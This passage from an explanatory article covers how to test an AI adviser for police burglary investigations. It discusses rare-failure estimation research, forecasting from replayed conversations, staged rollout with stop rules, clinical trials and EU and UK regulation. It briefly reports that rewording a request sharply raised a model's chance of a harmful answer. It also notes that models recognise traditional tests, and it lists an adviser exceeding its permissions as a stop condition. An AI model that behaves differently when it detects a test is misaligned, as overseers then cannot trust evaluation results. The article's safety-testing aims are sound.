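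In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's internals, and it counts only the failures that an automated judge recognises. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, whereas an investigation takes many steps.

More worryingly, they found that an ordinary rewording of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, one of the five models, from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An adviser's error rate on one officer's summary of a burglary may therefore differ greatly from its error rate on another officer's summary of the same facts. The developer could have several officers summarise each test case, then report the worst result as well as the average.

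Another approach is to use a sample of queries to forecast failures in a much larger number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimated the probability that each query in a sample would make the model fail. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities, Q(n), grew with the number of queries, n. They assumed that log(−log Q(n)) falls in a straight line as log n rises, and fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

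For example, suppose the worst of 100 burglary files has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a false accusation, and the worst of 1,000 files has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in files. The developer could then estimate, without having seen any false accusations, that the worst of 10,000 files would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

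Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

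A tenfold difference matters a lot when the failure is a wrongful arrest. A department that makes 120 arrests a year would make one wrongful arrest in about 83 years at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but one in about eight years at 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model can express the same dangerous information in many ways.

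Newer methods estimate the chance of even rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One technique it discusses splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose there are five increasingly dangerous levels, and an answer has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each one from the one before. Its chance of reaching the last is 1 in 100,000, but the developer can estimate each step from a modest sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, but regularly shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

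Such tiny probabilities matter most for products with very many users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. A burglary adviser handles far fewer cases, and its most damaging errors may be common on the files that cause them. If it always trusts a misread number plate, the developer needs to find files with misread plates, because sampling more answers to other files will not help.

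### Replaying recent use

A developer can make the test cases more realistic by replaying recent work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having an unreleased model write a new one. The company counts the bad replies, forecasts how often they will occur after release, and later compares the forecast with the rate in real use.

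OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made similar forecasts for earlier models after their release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

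Replays also make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones, while it recognised traditional tests almost every time. Outsiders can use a version of the method with public chat data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026) reports that these replays still gave useful estimates. OpenAI puts the average error at a factor of 2.44 with public data and 1.75 with its own recent data.

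OpenAI warns that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it does not replace adversarial tests for the rarest failures. For the burglary adviser, replays would be most useful after an update. The developer could run the old and new versions on last month's files and have detectives examine every case where the two recommended different actions. But this comparison would miss any mistake that both versions made.

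### Four stages of real use

None of these estimates is good enough to justify giving the adviser its full role at once. A department can start with a role where the adviser's mistakes cannot affect a suspect, and expand it as evidence accumulates. The numbers in this plan are only examples, and a real department would have to justify its own.

| Stage | What the adviser does | When to move on | When to stop |
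|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Works on live files while its output stays hidden from detectives | After 300 arrest recommendations with no serious error | At the first serious error |
| Advice with mandatory checks | Advises detectives, who must check every arrest recommendation against independent records | After a controlled trial shows better investigations and no sign of more wrongful arrests | At any wrongful arrest, or at four serious errors in 100 recommendations |
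| Limited use | Also searches police records without prior approval, in one district and for burglary only | After a year of satisfactory random audits | As in the previous stage, or if it exceeds its permissions |
| Wider use with monitoring | Does the same work in more districts, added one at a time | No further stage | As in the previous stage |

In shadow mode, a reviewer outside the investigation checks what the adviser would have done. A serious error might be recommending an arrest when the suspect's alibi was already in police records. If the adviser recommends arrests about as often as detectives make them, it would make 300 recommendations in ten months across three departments with 120 arrests a year each. Failing the test has minor consequences at this stage, so a single serious error can be grounds for more training.

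Shadow mode has two weaknesses. First, if the adviser names someone whom detectives never investigate, nobody may find out whether it was right. The reviewer can look for records that would clear that person, but should not send officers to question them just to complete the test. Second, the reviewer needs a rule for when to share the adviser's findings with the department, which can't ignore evidence that a man in custody is innocent just to keep the experiment clean.

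Once detectives can see the advice, they should record their own view of the case first, to reduce automation bias. The department can now count serious errors that the checks catch before anyone makes an arrest. If the true error rate is 1%, four or more errors in 100 recommendations will occur only about 2% of the time, so seeing that many is good evidence that the rate is higher. If a wrongful arrest does happen, the department should stop using the adviser immediately while it finds out why the checks failed.

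The person who can stop the system should not be responsible for making the project succeed. The department should write down the rule for stopping it before the first case, because the staff who saw a warning during OpenAI's tests in June 2026 let the run continue. After any substantial update, the department should test the adviser on replayed files and run it in shadow mode again, since the earlier clean record came from a different system.

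### What controlled trials can measure

An AI that advises clinicians is a close parallel to one that advises detectives. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues tested AI Consult, a language-model assistant, in 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. The assistant read a clinician's notes during a visit and gave a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it found. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to a group that saw the signals or a group for which the assistant ran in the background without showing them its signals.

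The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the signals. The silent signals also let the researchers compare how often each group's visits ended with a serious warning unresolved. But patients' reports of their recovery did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the research, so an independent trial would be valuable.

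The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden measured missed cancers more directly. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening in which AI helped radiologists and selected which scans needed two readers. Researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Screening found 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other.

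A trial of the burglary adviser would need many cases even if police could identify every wrongful arrest. Suppose detectives wrongly arrest 2% of burglary suspects without the adviser and 1% with it. A trial would need about 2,300 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. One department would take 38 years to make that many arrests.

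A trial can measure common faults in investigations much faster. Suppose detectives fail to check the alibi in 30% of arrests without the adviser and 20% with it. About 290 arrests in each group would be enough to detect that difference, and five departments could supply them in a year. An alibi check does not guarantee a correct arrest, but Osorio's case shows why it is worth measuring. The trial should assign whole teams of detectives at random, because a detective who learns a good habit from the adviser will probably use it on cases handled without the adviser.

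### Rules for testing police AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies certain police systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation. The burglary adviser would almost certainly count as high-risk. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes law enforcement, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

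Article 60 of the Act covers tests of such systems in real conditions before they go on the market. A national authority must approve the developer's test plan, and the test can last six months, with a possible six-month extension. Participants must normally give informed consent. Police can test without it if asking would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. The tester must also delete their personal data afterwards.

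These conditions suit shadow mode and would make it very hard to run a test in which the adviser's output could lead to an arrest. They also limit what shadow mode can establish. A year of testing in one department would produce about 120 arrest recommendations, enough to put an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate at best. The rule that the tester must delete personal data protects people who never agreed to take part, but it also makes it hard to revisit a recommendation when new evidence overturns a conviction years later, and so removes some of the best evidence of the adviser's mistakes.

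Britain relies more on guidance. In June 2026, the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that develops, tests and distributes AI tools to police forces in England and Wales, with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). In its policy, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Home Office wants forces to base any use of AI on "a robust assessment of algorithms before use", with clear operating procedures and clear accountability for the system's performance and for how officers use its output.

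PoliceAI is supposed to help forces follow the College of Policing's national guidance. The College says that the guidance creates no new obligations and that forces should read it alongside existing professional standards and a checklist for responsible AI. The College's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* recommends that a force planning a trial start a risk assessment and find out which other police systems the tool will connect to. The guidance is flexible enough that a force can try a harmless translation tool without months of paperwork. But a "robust assessment" of a tool that influences arrests needs a stated error rate and enough cases to support it.

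Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports on a study that found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales, and a widening gap between ambition and accountability. In one early trial, AI reviewed 800 hours of video from a kidnapping case in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. A single guilty plea doesn't show how often the tool misses people or picks out the wrong ones.

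A public register of police AI may make such claims easier to check. The National Police Chiefs' Council expected a first version in autumn 2026. For each tool that can influence an arrest, the register could list how many cases the force tested, how many serious errors it found, how it established the truth, and who has authority to switch the tool off.
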